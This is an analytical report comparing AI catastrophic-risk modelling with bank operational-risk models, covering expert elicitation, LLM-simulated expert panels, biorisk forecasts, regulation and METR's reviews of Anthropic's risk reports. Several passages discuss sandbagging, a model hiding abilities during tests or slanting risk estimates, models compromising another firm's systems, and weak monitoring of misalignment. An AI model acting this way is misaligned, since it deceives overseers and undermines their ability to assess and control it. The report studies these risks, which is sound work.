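Developers don't always know about their own incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security test without enough safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. By late September the count had reached tens of thousands, according to an Axios report relayed by Marcus (2026) in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*. Most had caused no known real-world harm. A modeller who had relied on the public count a few months earlier would have underestimated the frequency of at least the minor incidents by orders of magnitude.

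Mandatory reporting may improve the data, as it did for banks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The deadlines range from two to 15 days, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), whereas reports can take months to reach the public databases.

Even a complete record of cyberattacks wouldn't show how much of the harm was due to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 22 experts. It notes that the common trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether attackers used AI, even when other sources confirm that they did. As criminals come to use AI routinely, data on attacks without it will also become scarce, and modellers will lose the baseline from which they measure uplift.

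Modellers of common cybercrime have many more events to work with than a bank had, but they know much less about each one. A bank knew about most of its own losses. Murray and colleagues found that cybercriminals reveal little, and mostly about their successes, and that companies often conceal attacks to protect their reputations.

There are almost no biological attacks to count. Murray and colleagues suggest that the absence of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, but that bound is loose. If a type of attack hasn't happened in 50 years, its yearly probability could still be as high as 6%, because an attack with that probability has about a 5% chance of not happening in 50 years. Attackers in those years also didn't have today's AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no relevant historical data on loss of control.

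### Curves with a maximum

SaferAI's cyber models describe experts' uncertainty with beta distributions for probabilities and a variant called PERT for quantities such as the harm per attack. Both distributions have a maximum. That suits a probability, which can't exceed 100%, but an amount of money has no natural limit.

Suppose an expert is 90% confident that an attack would cost between $1 million and $100 million. A lognormal curve with these amounts as its 5th and 95th percentiles has a median of $10 million and a σ of 1.4. Its 99.9th percentile is

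$10 million × e^(3.09 × 1.4) ≈ $756 million.

A PERT distribution with a minimum of zero, a most likely value of $10 million and the same 95th percentile has a 99.9th percentile of only about $156 million, and it rules out any cost above about $200 million. Both curves give a 5% probability of a cost above $100 million, but their one-in-1,000 costs differ almost fivefold. A curve with a maximum understates the extremes but not necessarily the average, which is higher here with the PERT distribution, at $40 million compared with $27 million.

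In SaferAI's models, these curves describe uncertainty about the average harm per attack, not the spread of harm across individual attacks. Extreme attacks raise that average, but experts may not allow for them. If 999 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is $1.1 million. An expert thinking of typical attacks would estimate $100,000, which is too low by a factor of 11. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risk when the tail is heavy, and they recommend modelling the tail separately. But a modeller who did so would face the banks' problem of choosing a curve for losses that nobody has seen. If the studies that found an infinite mean for cyber losses are right, the experts have no finite average to estimate.

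When the tail is lighter, an average is easier to estimate than a 99.9% value-at-risk. In the banks' running example, raising σ from 1.8 to 2.2 multiplied the one-in-10,000 loss by 4.4 but the average loss by only 2.2. The tail is therefore less of a problem for models of common cybercrime, as long as nobody treats their output as an estimate of the worst possible year.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same equation as the LDA. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a modeller can't choose the severity curve for catastrophes without some idea of what could go wrong, and that some AI catastrophes may be ones nobody has imagined. Basel's seven event types, by contrast, covered almost everything that had ever happened to a bank.

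Their remedy resembles banks' scenario analysis. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would independently estimate the probability and cost of each. US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In a 2024 questionnaire, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the area affected. Carpenter and colleagues doubt that anyone could yet describe a biological weapon designed with AI in such detail. Repeating the exercise should reduce the number of unimagined events, but the probabilities would still be expert judgements.

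### Steps that succeed or fail together

The next table shows the overall probability of success for an attack that needs five equally difficult steps, depending on how they are related.

| Chance of each step | Steps are independent | Steps succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 90% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 10% |

A wrong assumption about whether the steps are independent matters most when each step is difficult, as the steps probably are for an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. If five steps each have a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.001% if the steps are independent, but 10% if anyone who succeeds at one succeeds at them all. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

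Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection. Jackson's co-authors include Murray and others who build such models, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

SaferAI avoids part of the problem by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. If five steps always succeed or fail together, with a 50% chance of success, an expert should answer 50% for the first step and 100% for each of the others, which multiply to 50%. But if the expert forgets the condition and answers 50% for every step, the product is about 3%.

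The models don't link the other factors in the same way. In the previous section's example, expected yearly harm averaged $1,296 million when the four factors varied independently. If all four are always high or low together, the average rises to $1,768 million, and the probability of the highest figure, $3.1 billion, rises from one in 16 to one in two. Drawing each round's values from a single expert captures some of this effect, because that expert may be pessimistic about everything. But SaferAI's simulation doesn't account for more criminals attempting an attack if it works more often, although Murray and colleagues think this is likely.

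Adding such links would require many more estimates. Five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45, and there is little data on how any pair moves together. Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the links could defeat the purpose of including them. Banks faced the same choice when deciding whether to model links between losses with copulas.

AI risk models also depend on a shared input, the results of capability tests. If testers underestimate what an AI system can do, every model that uses their results will underestimate the risk. The testers might not try hard enough, or the system might deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such an error to matter more than any other parameter once modellers include it. The problem is most serious for loss of control, because a system that would resist human control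 might also hide its abilities during a test.

### A process that changes with each new system

The settlements after 2008 showed that a bank's past losses could be a poor guide to its future ones. AI changes much faster than banking. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, one of SaferAI's two benchmarks. By October 2025 the best result was 55%.

Once AI systems can solve every task in a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. SaferAI's models would then assign the same risk to all of them, even if the latest was far more capable than the others. SaferAI would have to find harder tasks and ask its experts for new estimates.

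Criminals change their methods too. According to Murray and colleagues, the ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' data, but now increasingly just steals it. If a model includes an encryption step with a 50% chance of success, it gives half the correct probability of success for a group that no longer needs that step. Defenders also adapt, sometimes during a single attack. Jackson and colleagues therefore describe current models as snapshots. The workshop generally favoured updating them after important events, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than only on fixed dates.

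New kinds of attack are harder to allow for. SaferAI's team chose mostly scenarios that had been common in the past and acknowledged that this could exclude novel ones, such as AI-powered worms (programs that spread by themselves between computers). In December 2025 it expected novel scenarios to make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Six months later, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a worm that used publicly available AI models to adapt its strategy as it spread, as Matias and Zhang report. The team may still have been right about the amount of harm, since this was a demonstration and not an attack, but a model based on past attacks would not have included the worm.

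AI risk models have one advantage over the LDA here, because a modeller can enter a new AI system's benchmark scores before anyone has misused the system. This helps only while the relationship between scores and harm stays the same, and attackers and defenders keep changing that relationship.

### Which results could anyone check?

Different outputs of an AI risk model would need very different evidence:

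| Output | Could later events check it? |
|---|---|
| Number of common attacks, and how often they succeed | Partly, though attackers and victims conceal many |
| Average yearly cost of common attacks | Roughly, though sources disagree about damage |
| Share of the increase that is due to AI | Not without other evidence |
| Yearly cost of rare attacks, such as sabotage of a power grid | Hardly, within a useful time |
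| Probability of an AI-enabled epidemic or loss of control | Hardly, and a confirmation would come too late |

Suppose a model predicts that AI will double the number of successful ransomware attacks from 1,000 to 2,000 a year. If attacks are independent, chance alone would rarely move the yearly total by more than about 6%, so a single year of good data would show whether the number had doubled. One of SaferAI's models similarly predicts that each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that combine encryption with theft once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, the other benchmark. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice, but hard to attribute to a particular level of AI, because AI and crime are both constantly changing.

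For a rare catastrophe, the check is as weak as it was for the 99.9% standard. According to Jackson and colleagues, nobody can show that a model of such a catastrophe is accurate unless the events it is supposed to help prevent occur.

The workshop therefore discussed weaker checks. A modeller can vary each input to see how much the result changes, or test whether different sets of estimates lead to the same ranking of the most important factors. These checks can show that a model is unreliable, but not that it is correct.

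### Testing one step at a time

Banks couldn't run an experiment to find out how large a once-in-1,000-years loss would be. AI modellers can't run one for a catastrophe either, but they can test some of the steps that lead to one. In an uplift study, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one access to an AI system and compare how many people in each group complete a task. Developers already run such studies with novice hackers. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with a risk model's estimates before adding the results to the model, and SaferAI's team wants to publish its predictions in advance.

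In the previous section's example, AI raised a criminal group's chance of getting into a network from 40% to 50%. A study comparing about 390 people using AI with 390 working without it would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of this size. With only 50 people on each side, the margin of error for the difference would be about 19 percentage points either way, almost twice the effect. A study of 780 people would be expensive but feasible, whereas the bank in the running example could not collect the 1,200 years of records it needed.

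Researchers can test parts of a biological attack in a similar way. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams played malicious groups planning such an attack. Access to a language model made little difference to the teams' success. The exercise is a poor guide to today's much stronger systems, and it tested only planning, not the ability to make a weapon. But it produced evidence about one step without anyone having to wait for an attack. Checking a model of biological attacks is therefore about as hard as checking a bank's model, because the AI modeller can test some steps but not the final probability, just as the bank could test its curve against ordinary losses but not extreme ones.

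Experiments can't measure every step. Murray and colleagues note that researchers can't run a realistic study of the most capable state hackers, or of AI systems that don't exist yet. A study of volunteers also can't show how many people would want to attack. And estimating one step accurately removes only part of the error in the overall probability. If the estimates for five steps are each 20% too high, the overall probability is about 2.5 times its true value, and correcting one of them still leaves it at about 2.1 times.

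Modellers can avoid some of these errors by estimating relative uplift, the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it, which was 2.6 in the example. If there are twice as many criminal groups as the modeller thought, harm doubles both with and without AI, and the ratio stays the same. But every error in the frequency or the severity curve directly affects an absolute 99.9% figure.

But a regulator with a risk threshold still needs the absolute level of risk. The ratio also doesn't work for a new type of attack, because the baseline is zero. Loss of control has no baseline, since the harm can't occur without AI. A modeller has to estimate its absolute probability without any past events to start from.

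## Is expert judgement about AI harm more reliable than banks' scenarios were?

Researchers collect expert judgement about AI harm more carefully than most banks collected scenarios, which avoids some of the faults of the banks' workshops. Whether the resulting estimates are more accurate is much less clear. In two cases where later evidence could test their estimates, experts on AI and biology made large errors, one too high and one too low.

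### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI's team used the IDEA protocol for its ransomware model. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain the protocol in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates in several rounds and see one another's answers in between:

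1. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a private estimate.
2. The experts compare their estimates and discuss the reasons for any differences, with the help of a facilitator.
3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. The researchers combine the second estimates mathematically.

In a bank workshop, managers could hear a senior colleague's figure before they had thought of their own. Many banks also settled on a single cost and frequency for each event, which hid any disagreement. Under IDEA, the experts give their own estimates before the discussion and don't have to agree after it.

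For each quantity, SaferAI's experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Stating the confidence solves a problem bank modellers had when managers named a "worst" cost. Suppose an expert thinks an attack would cost between $1 million and $50 million. On a lognormal curve, the cost that one attack in 1,000 exceeds is about $790 million if the expert is 80% confident in this range, but $154 million if they are 95% confident.

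SaferAI's team also gave the experts practice questions and advice on forecasting. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, ran the discussion and questioned the experts' reasoning.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence that the protocol works. In tests on questions about natural resources, the group's combined estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion cleared up ambiguous wording and improved the estimates further. But combining estimates only cancels errors that point in different directions, so if every expert overestimates what criminals can do with AI, the group will too.

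### Nine experts and one ransomware model

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate the model's ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 best guesses per round, with ranges and reasons. This took weeks or months. The nine who were willing to do it may not have been typical of the field.

The team checked whether the experts' stated uncertainty made sense. An expert who disagrees with everyone else has a reason to be less certain and to give a wider range. For each expert, the team calculated the correlation between how wide the ranges were and how far the best guesses were from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean the ranges always widened as the guesses moved away from the average, and 0 would mean the two were unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

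A low figure suggests that an expert is overconfident about some answers or too cautious about others, but an expert who knows something the others don't may be right to disagree with confidence. A high figure doesn't prove accuracy, since all nine experts could be wrong in the same direction. Still, nobody made even this limited check on bank scenarios.

The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups and the harm per attack, and they disagreed more about these when the AI system was more capable. They disagreed less about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 100%. The baseline chance of getting into a network was 60%, so AI could raise it by two-thirds at most, whereas the number of groups could grow tenfold.

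A few very high estimates can therefore dominate the result. Suppose eight experts think AI will double the harm and the ninth thinks it will multiply it by 50. The average multiplier is 7.3, far above what eight of the nine believe. Something similar happened in the study, where the average increase in total risk was above the middle half of the experts' combined distribution. Banks' results also depended heavily on a few extreme losses, but those losses had happened, while an expert's extreme estimate may be a mistake.

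Some answers were probably mistakes. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

### Experts simulated by a language model

The process was so slow that the team simulated the experts for its other eight models. It asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, to answer as each of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists. A second round of estimates didn't noticeably improve the answers, so the team used only one round. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

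To test this method, the team also had the simulated experts make estimates for the ransomware model. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk differed in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

The gap can be this large because the model multiplies three quantities. If the simulated experts' figure for each is half the human experts' figure, the product is an eighth as large. If each is 70% lower, the product is about one thirty-seventh as large. Close agreement on the probabilities does little to reduce this gap.

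The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, which may only mean that the simulated ones were too similar. The human experts' combined distribution developed a heavier tail as AI became more capable, but the simulated experts' showed no such pattern. The simulated experts sometimes even estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI system, although the team had told them it could do everything the weaker one could.

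Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts could judge how difficult hacking tasks were and adjusted their estimates sensibly for stronger attackers or defenders. For AI systems with known scores on both benchmarks, switching benchmarks changed the estimates by at most 3.6 percentage points. These checks usefully test consistency, but a consistent method can still give estimates that are ten times too low.

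The same caution applies to studies that find a high correlation between simulated and human estimates. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues considered such findings promising, but the correlation would be perfect even if simulated experts always gave a tenth of the human figure. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) therefore concentrates on how to evaluate simulated panels rigorously before anyone uses them in a risk model.

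Jackson and colleagues also warn that using a language model to estimate AI risk is circular, because the model is the same kind of system as those it assesses. A language model that underestimates what AI can do would underestimate the risk too. A more capable one might detect the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Newer models may well make better estimates than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but they could also be better at detecting that purpose and slanting their answers.

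### One reviewer and three false estimates

SaferAI's team also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice errors in the baseline figures. It falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all 12. The expert objected to all three false ones. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity.

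Catching all three false estimates is encouraging, because a reviewer who sees a finished model may stay too close to its figures, and this one didn't. But a reviewer who notices only half of all false estimates would catch all three one time in eight. A reviewer who objects to almost everything would catch them too, so it also matters how many of the nine genuine figures a reviewer rejects.

The test was also easier than the experts' main task. A reviewer can compare a baseline figure with past attacks, but nobody has records of attacks using an AI system that doesn't exist yet. And a badly wrong figure is much easier to spot than the smaller errors that build up when a model multiplies its estimates.

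### Forecasts of an epidemic

Biology provides better evidence because researchers have compared experts' expectations with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how large language models (LLMs) might affect the risk of biological attacks. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how 13 possible advances in AI would change their answers, and how much safeguards would help.

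| Situation | Median expert's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI systems and screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the difference between the second and third rows is odd. Doing well on a test is only a sign that AI might help people make a virus, so one would expect the risk to be higher if AI had actually enabled half of non-experts to make one. The difference is small and may be chance.

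The experts estimated that the risk would multiply by five if AI matched the virologists on the test, which most participants expected only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A later study found the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*:

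| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Only about four people in the AI group succeeded, so a modest benefit is still possible. But that group's true success rate is plausibly between roughly 1% and 13%, well below the median forecast.

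Experts underestimated how well AI would do on a test but overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. SaferAI's experts similarly had to judge how benchmark scores relate to real attacks. If cybersecurity experts overestimate AI's help as the virologists did, the simulated experts' lower figures may be closer to the truth. But the laboratory result may not apply to hacking, because laboratory work requires manual skill, while a hacker can let an AI system do much of the work.

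The estimates of the epidemic itself were even less certain. Before seeing the trial's results, 77 forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The median was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier study, although AI had by then passed the test that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the forecasters and the exact question were different, but it suggests that answers about hypothetical advances may be a poor guide to what experts will think once the advances happen.

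Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Estimates of the risk under various future trial results also moved closer together. But the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the new evidence, so some may have followed the group.

### Can anyone score estimates of rare events?

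A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is easy to test when there are many questions and the answers arrive soon. If an expert gives 80% ranges for 20 quantities, about 16 of the ranges should contain the true value, and if only ten do, the expert is overconfident.

Rare events give as little feedback on experts' estimates as they did on banks' models. If one expert puts the yearly probability of a major epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, it would take almost 250 years without a major epidemic for the evidence to favour the first expert by 20 to one.

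Researchers therefore look at how well the same people do on short-term questions. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about long-term threats to humanity and about nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. In the laboratory study the superforecasters did better, though Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one small comparison. Neither result supports relying on specialists alone.

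Short-term accuracy also does little to settle the long-term disagreement. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory results. Before seeing those results, the middle half of this group put the probability of an outbreak between 0.01% and 0.725%, still a 70-fold range. Forecasting contests can identify people who weigh evidence well, but they can't show which of them is right about an event none of them has seen.

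Questions about cybercrime will give quicker feedback. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert expected them to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, or $31 billion if it is rapid. Only one of these forecasts can be tested, because only one kind of progress will happen. Reported losses had already doubled in three years, and the same growth rate would take them to about $27 billion in 2026, so a figure between the two forecasts would be weak evidence about how much AI contributed.

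### What better procedure can fix

| Weakness of bank scenarios | Effect of the IDEA protocol |
|---|---|
| Participants hear others' figures first | Private first estimates prevent this |
| Nobody defines the "worst" case | Stated confidence makes the range clear |
| A single figure hides disagreement | Separate final estimates preserve it |
| Overconfidence | May be lower, but SaferAI's experts varied widely |
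| Anchoring | Mostly remains |
| A motive to give low figures | Depends on who the experts are |
| No feedback on rare events | Remains |

Anchoring remains a problem because experts need information before they can answer. SaferAI's team gave them the baseline figures and past incidents, just as banks gave managers a record of losses. Murray and colleagues also suspect that showing the experts all five benchmark tasks together may have encouraged them to give a higher estimate for each harder task. Withholding this information would reduce anchoring, but the experts would know less about the problem.

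Outside experts don't have the incentive that bank managers had to keep their business units' capital low, although some have financial ties to AI companies, which the next section considers.

The best remedy for the lack of feedback is to ask experts about things that researchers can soon measure. *Scalable Delphi* notes that some established protocols give more weight to experts who perform better. An AI modeller could ask experts to predict the results of several experiments with volunteers, then give more weight to those who came closest. After the Active Site trial, for example, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat would show whether they had learned from their earlier error or had overcorrected. Over time, testing predictions this way could make estimates of individual steps more reliable than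 most bank scenarios were. The probability of the whole catastrophe would still depend on steps that no experiment can cover.

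## Could regulators compare and trust AI developers' own risk figures?

Regulators have few figures to compare. None of the main rules in force in December 2026 requires AI developers to give a numerical probability of catastrophe, and developers mostly describe their risks in words. If a law let a company's own figure decide whether it could release a system, the company, like a bank, would have a reason to prefer a low figure. Outsiders would need the company's evidence to check that figure, and at present they mostly see such evidence at the company's invitation.

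### What the law asks for

The European Union comes closest to requiring a risk model. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or loss of control. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code must work out how each systemic risk could lead to harm, then estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that researchers don't agree on which methods qualify. The companies also write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

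California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a description of how they assess catastrophic risk, and a summary of the assessment when they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It sets no numerical threshold for probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A developer that picked the most optimistic of several defensible models could probably rely on that exception.

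New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows the Californian law. It creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

The US Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The article mentions no numerical limit on risk in any of the three.

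When estimates are this uncertain, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Suppose the evidence is consistent with a yearly risk anywhere between one in 100,000 and one in 500. A developer that must show the risk is low will struggle to get approval, while a government that must show it is high will struggle to block the release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the criticism that the draft would have made it extremely hard for the government to block a model.

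### Comparing an estimate with a limit

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that companies use risk thresholds to help choose their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They considered risk estimates too unreliable to decide directly whether a company should release a system, but thought estimates could play a more direct part if they became more reliable. They also thought that regulators rather than companies should ultimately set the limits.

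*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could apply such a limit. The company first decides how much risk to accept, then turns this into paired conditions: if a system reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous capabilities, its safeguards must be at least a certain strength. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 a year, and a system with that score would create a risk of one in 500 without safeguards. The safeguards must then remove 95% of the risk. If the risk without safeguards is really one in 100, they must remove 99%. Staff can check the paired conditions without estimating any probabilities, but whether the conditions keep risk within the limit depends on the accuracy of the original estimate.

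A rule that compared estimates with a limit would also have to specify which estimate to use. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its system's yearly risk is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 500. The median estimate is one in 100,000, but the average is about one in 4,800. If the limit were one in 10,000, the system would pass if the rule used the median but fail if it used the average.

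The same goes for the scope of the limit. If ten systems each create an independent risk of just under one in 10,000, their combined risk is nearly one in 1,000. A limit for each system would let a developer add risk by releasing more systems, and a limit for each developer would let total risk grow with the number of developers.

### The motive to choose a low figure

A bank gained a little from every reduction in its capital figure. With a binding threshold of one in 10,000, a developer would gain nothing by lowering its estimate from five in 10,000 to two, but it might gain billions of dollars by lowering it from 1.1 in 10,000 to 0.9. Its modellers would face the most pressure when their estimate was close to the limit, and a regulator should expect a suspicious number of estimates just below it.

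Like a bank, the developer could lower its figure without falsifying anything. In the earlier example of nine experts, the developer could leave out the one very high estimate, perhaps because it looked like a misunderstanding, and report that AI multiplies the harm by 2 instead of 7.3.

Anthropic's reports on its own models include a case where two different risk ratings were defensible. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that unauthorised actions by the company's systems would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers a similar risk under the heading of misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts on goals its developers didn't intend. The company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in that report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk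 Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could plausibly support the old rating too.

Anthropic chose the higher of two risk ratings, "low" rather than "very low", when no law penalized it for doing so. This is some evidence that developers can be candid about their risks under present rules. But if a legal limit had separated the two ratings, Anthropic could have honestly chosen "very low" on the same evidence and stayed within the limit.

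A developer that writes its own limits can also change them. The August report includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such an update may correct a badly worded threshold or weaken it, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Mowshowitz also reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

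Banks' shareholders had at least one reason to want accurate risk figures, because they bore the first losses. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people with no stake in the developer. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the owners can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion a year. A developer that estimated risk only to protect its owners could leave out nine-tenths of the expected harm.

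Two developers could each follow a recognised standard and still measure different things. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the ISO 31000 definition, a developer could count a lawsuit as a bigger risk than an injury for which nobody sues.

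In another respect, developers have less motive than banks had to report a low figure, at least for now. An AMA bank needed more capital whenever its figure rose. A developer that signs the EU Code has to add safeguards or hold back a model if it judges the risk unacceptable, but it makes that judgement by its own criteria. Otherwise, a high estimate mainly does some harm to a developer's reputation and attracts regulators' attention.

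### What METR accepted, and why

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. Its reviews are the best available test of how far an outsider can check a developer's conclusion about risk.

The misalignment section of the 186-page August report argues from eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". A third is that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment exists. This section is the most formal part of the report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic treats automated research and chemical and biological weapons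 less formally.

A regulator would find it hard to compare risk estimates expressed in words, because companies can use the same words for different probabilities. Suppose two companies both say that a dangerous misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist and that, if it does, someone is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If the first company means 1% and 80%, the chance that the misalignment exists and nobody prevents the catastrophe is 0.2%. If the second means 5% and 60%, the chance is 2%, ten times as high.

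In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

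Their agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than its method, and that support will weaken as the models become more capable. Their doubt about detection matters more to a regulator. Suppose a developer's method produces a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A regulator who initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is high should lower that estimate only to about 17% after reading a "low" rating.

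The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they did not inspect the systems it describes. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After its comments, the reviewers made only minor changes, which did not affect their conclusions.

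An earlier review had also judged the conclusion separately from the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, question wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If 15 people answer a survey and all say no, as many as 18% of the wider group might still say yes. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

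METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A regulator without its own tests would have had to either trust an inadequate argument or reject a conclusion that was probably right.

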